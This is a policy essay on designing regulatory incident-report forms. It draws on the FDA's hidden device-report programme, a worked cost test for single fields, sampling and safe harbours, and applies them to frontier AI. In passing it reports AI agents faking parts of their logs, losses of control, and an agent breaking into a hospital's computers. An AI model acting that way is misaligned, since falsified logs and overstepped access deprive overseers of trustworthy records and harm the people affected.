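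The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and published the old data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* put the total at 5.7 million incidents. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* says manufacturers had reported more than 350,000 apparent breast-implant injuries in summaries, and the published data included most of them. These numbers don't measure harm caused by devices because, as Shuren pointed out, such reports can be incomplete, duplicated, unverified or biased.

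FDA officials had the stapler data throughout, yet the agency kept staplers in its lowest-risk category, alongside tongue depressors, until after the investigation. Advisers recommended a stricter category in May 2019, and the FDA later adopted one. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that publication helped prompt a decision officials could have made earlier. A field can therefore be worth keeping because outsiders will read it, even if the regulator already has the information.

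The case for bulk summaries is weaker for frontier AI because the volume is much lower. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives over two million device reports a year, whereas OpenAI admitted to about 80 losses of control. Summaries make more sense for frequent minor failures, such as the 744 lesser misrankings in the triage example. AI regulators could copy two safeguards from the FDA's newer programme. Its summaries appear in the public database, and manufacturers can't use them for deaths or serious injuries. Since 2017 the FDA has also required a public count of the events behind each summary filed under the old exemptions. That single number would have prevented much of the confusion over staplers.

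### A cost test for a single field

The EPA and the FDA knew roughly how much burden their long forms imposed but had no way to weigh it against what they learned from them. A simple calculation can at least show how useful a field would have to be to be worth keeping.

Suppose a regulator receives N reports a year. Adding a field costs c for each report, so asking everyone costs Nc. Alternatively, officials can leave the field out and ask later, when a report looks suspicious. Each such request costs C, and they make one for a share q of the reports, so the requests cost NqC. But officials will miss some cases. Let m be the share of reports that needed action but that nobody flagged because the field was missing, and let L be the average loss from each. The missed cases then cost NmL. Dividing everything by N gives the condition for asking everyone:

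**c < qC + mL**

The example below uses NHTSA's forecast of crash reports and its labour cost of about $126 an hour. The other values are illustrative.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per year (N) | 9,574 | NHTSA's forecast |
| Time to fill in the field (c) | 0.1 hours, or six minutes | Assumed |
| Share of reports followed up (q) | 2% | Assumed |
| Time to answer a later request (C) | 3 hours | Assumed |
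| Loss from one missed case (L) | $1 million | Assumed |

Asking everyone for the information in the field takes companies 957 hours a year, compared with 574 hours for asking later (about 191 requests at three hours each). The field therefore adds 383 hours a year, at a cost of about $48,000. That cost is worth paying if the field prevents a $1 million loss more often than about once in 21 years, or once in every 198,000 reports.

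The answer depends on how long the field takes to fill in. Entering a software version in one minute would take 160 hours a year in total, less than the follow-up requests would, so the field would be worth including even if it never prevented a loss. A field that took an hour would cost about $1.1 million a year more than asking later, so it would have to prevent more than one $1 million loss every year to be worth including. Traffic-signal timing might take that long, because a company would have to get it from a city.

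The share of reports that officials follow up matters too. For the six-minute field, asking every company becomes less burdensome once officials question more than one company in 30. The earlier estimate for the EU register uses the same calculation but makes no allowance for missed cases. In that estimate, the saving from deleting the summary of reasons disappears if authorities question one provider in seven.

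If developers filed 80 frontier AI incident reports a year, a six-minute field would take eight hours in total and cost about $400 more than asking for the information later. A missed case could be far worse than a car crash. California's form could include the model's name and version at almost no cost.

However, companies worry less about the time an answer takes than about how it might be used in court. If each answer had a one in 10,000 chance of adding $1 million to a settlement, a company would count that as $100 per report, about eight times the cost of the six minutes. It is debatable whether a regulator should count it too. Compensation moves money from the company to the person it harmed, so society doesn't lose the $1 million. Legal fees and damage from a leaked secret are real losses, so they belong in c, along with the time officials spend reading the answer.

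The weakest part of the test is m, because nobody knows how many cases officials missed. The field also prevents a loss only if someone reads the answer and acts on it. If officials would catch only one in ten relevant cases, such a case would have to occur about every two years for the field to be worth keeping. The test can't settle these questions, but under it, anyone who wants to delete a field because of its burden must also say how rare they think the missed cases are.

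### Why follow-up questions can't supply rates or trends

The calculation treats every report separately, so it undervalues fields that are useful mainly when reports are combined. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 crash reports with no software version, asks for the version in the 20 worst cases, and learns that 12 of those cars were running version 8. That is what one would expect by chance if 60% of all cars run version 8, but six times what one would expect if only 10% do. The regulator can't tell which is true from the 20 answers, because it asked only about cars that had crashed badly.

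Knowing the version in the other 980 reports would help officials learn whether version 8 makes crashes more severe. To learn whether it makes crashes more frequent, they would also need to know how many miles cars drove with each version, which they can't get from follow-up questions about individual crashes.

Trends have a similar problem because officials' suspicion varies over time. If a news story leads them to question 40 companies instead of 20, they will probably find more cases involving version 8, even if the number of crashes hasn't changed. If officials decide in 2028 that they should have tracked versions since 2026, they can go back only as far as the companies' records do.

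When a field is used to calculate a rate or a trend, the regulator should count the value of that statistic as part of the field's benefit. Mileage is the clearest example, because it rarely explains why a car hit something and would probably fail the test if that value were left out.

### Cheaper ways to collect the same information

Before deleting a field, a regulator can try to make it easier to fill in. The chemical inventory is the best evidence that this works. From 2001, EPA gave companies software that used a series of questions to work out whether they had to report, and checked their answers for errors. EPA estimated that the software cut the time for certain reporting tasks by 15%, which GAO put at about twice the annual saving from the 2006 rule. The public lost no information, and the data probably improved. EPA had also removed some items that it could look up in its other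 databases.

The 15% is the agency's own estimate, and the method suits systems with many reporters. More than 23,000 sites reported to the inventory in 2005, so the cost of the software was spread widely. California has only a few frontier developers, so it would gain less from elaborate software, but a web form that saves each company's details would still help.

One portal for several laws removes duplicate filing. EPA's electronic system receives a report once and passes it to participating states, so officials don't have to retype forms or reconcile different versions. The EU's proposed single entry point would do something similar for cyber incidents, though Commission staff based their claimed savings on an assumption rather than a trial. The portal would not initially help with AI incidents because legislators left out Article 73 reports.

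Companies using a portal would also still have to decide which laws apply. If a hospital system leaks patient data after an AI failure, the leak might fall under three laws with different definitions and deadlines, and the company would have to check each. Officials could simplify the portal by keeping only the fields that all the laws share, but they would lose specialised fields such as the model version. A better portal would let companies answer the common questions once and then complete a short section for each law. It would also need strong security, because it would hold descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses from thousands of companies.

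Size tiers give small reporters a shorter form. The 2006 chemical rule based its tier on the amount of waste, a weak approach because small releases were trivial in the national total but could be the only ones in a county. AI laws mostly use company size, which is an even less direct measure of harm. A tier based on the number of people affected would fit better, though a start-up may not know that number when it first registers.

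**Staged reports** let a company send a few facts immediately and the explanation later, so it doesn't have to guess. The EU's Code of Practice uses this approach, with updates at least every four weeks, and Sidhu and colleagues recommend a similar design. No trial shows how much time it saves, and two filings may take longer than one. The main danger is that the company never files the second report, which can happen under California's law. A staged form needs a compulsory final report and a field showing which stage each answer belongs to.

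EPA staff also considered reducing repetition by letting a site certify every other year that its releases had changed by less than 10%. They found that reports did change from year to year, and that 10% of a very large release was still a large amount. AI companies could similarly confirm that a technical file is unchanged instead of sending a new one. But the update that caused the misrankings in the triage example might have looked minor to the company, so the confirmation should depend on the version number, not on the company's opinion of what is significant.

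### Logs and preserved evidence

Automatic logs can collect details that nobody would have time to type. Sidhu and colleagues list users' interactions, agents' actions and changes in permissions among the records that help explain a failure. CSET recommends exploring automatic collection, and the FDA has gone further by planning a system that would search large sets of patient data for signs of faulty devices.

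The FDA's experience suggests that a regulator shouldn't delete a field just because an automatic system is planned. The agency started work on its system in 2012, but Congress was only beginning to fund the active surveillance part in the 2019 budget year. The plan also depends on a unique code on each device's label, which the software needs to identify the product a patient received. AI logs need a precise model version for the same reason. A regulator that removes version fields to save time would make later automation harder.

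Logs have other limits. Ford was collecting data from its cars but had not set up the system to transmit crash data, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. Sidhu and colleagues write that evidence of one failure may be spread among a developer, a cloud provider and the company that built the product, and that current memory systems for agents may not support an investigation. Conversation logs also contain private information, and removing names doesn't always prevent someone from identifying the user. Having companies keep most logs and send officials extracts would be safer than giving a regulator a permanent feed.

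A duty to preserve data therefore goes well with a short form. Preserving data takes much less work than writing a report, and it keeps follow-up possible. One of the stapler cases shows what can happen when evidence isn't preserved. In 2013, a 33-year-old woman bled to death during liver surgery in Illinois after what her surgeon described as a stapler malfunction. According to court records, someone threw the stapler away after the operation, and the manufacturer argued that her husband therefore couldn't prove a specific defect. The family settled its claims.

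Digital evidence can disappear just as easily, which is why GovAI wants rules on what developers must keep. These rules have to specify which records to keep and for how long, because keeping everything would be expensive and would put users' privacy at risk. They also don't help with reports that never raise suspicion. In the cost test, preservation stops C from becoming infinite but leaves m unchanged.

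### Sampling

A regulator can put the extra question to a random selection of reporters instead of asking everyone or only the suspicious cases. If one crash report in ten included the six-minute field, companies would spend 96 hours a year on it instead of 957. That would still be enough to measure a common pattern. If 20% of crashes happened in fog, for example, a sample of 957 reports would normally give a figure within two and a half percentage points of the true one. Unlike follow-up questions, a random sample is also fair to companies that have done nothing to attract attention.

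Sampling fails when the pattern is rare. Suppose a faulty sensor caused five of the 9,574 crashes. A one-in-ten sample would have only about an 8% chance of including at least two of them. For frontier AI, a state may receive only a few reports a year, which is too few to sample.

Regulators could also estimate the missing quantity in the cost test by sampling. They would pick reports that nobody had flagged, ask for the deleted information and see whether any of the reports had needed action. Finding such cases can show that a field is worth keeping, but an agency that finds none should be cautious about claiming that the field has no value. If officials checked 500 reports and found no missed case, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, and in the crash example a rate of one in 198,000 is enough to justify the field.

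### Safe harbours

A safe harbour may make answers franker and reduce the time lawyers spend on them, though it doesn't shorten the form. NHTSA estimates that lawyers account for about $55 of the $253 cost of a crash report, so even a safe harbour that made lawyers unnecessary would save only about a fifth of the cost.

The evidence on candour comes mostly from voluntary systems. Wei and Heim report that the US aviation regulator runs at least eight of them for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's systems. But an AI company has much more at stake in reporting that its agent broke into a hospital's computers than a pilot has in reporting a bird strike. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data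 that analysts couldn't compare.

A broad safe harbour would also weaken accountability. If a company could protect every damaging fact by putting it in a report, people harmed by its system might find it harder to win compensation. A narrower safe harbour could protect the company's early guesses about causes while leaving logs and other existing records available to courts. It could also exclude companies that report late or leave out facts they knew. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for learning and enforcement, which would protect candour better but could mean two reports for one event.

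### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a regulator to justify a form again. In the US, OMB's approvals already expire after at most three years. For its 2026 renewal, NHTSA had to publish its estimates and answer comments, but its approval appears to have lapsed before the agency finished. The risk is that if the duty to report ends automatically on the expiry date, anyone who wants it to end benefits from delay.

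Regular reviews aren't necessarily good ones, either. OMB was reviewing EPA's chemical forms every one or two years when it replaced newer estimates with older, higher ones. A useful review would have to examine what officials and outsiders did with each field, whether they had the staff to use it, and the result of the cost test with updated figures. It would also have to cover enough years, because a field meant to detect a rare failure may look useless for ten years and then provide enough benefit in one year to justify its cost.

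The case for putting expiry dates on exemptions is stronger. The FDA's programme grew from a planned 50,000 reports a year to nearly ten times that, while its list of exempt devices stopped being public. Robert Califf, who was deputy commissioner and then commissioner of the FDA between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme. If each exemption had ended after three years unless the FDA published a reason to renew it, somebody would have had to notice the growth. The EU could apply the same rule to the two fields it deleted from its register, restoring them after a few years unless authorities had shown that they could find doubtful exemptions without them.
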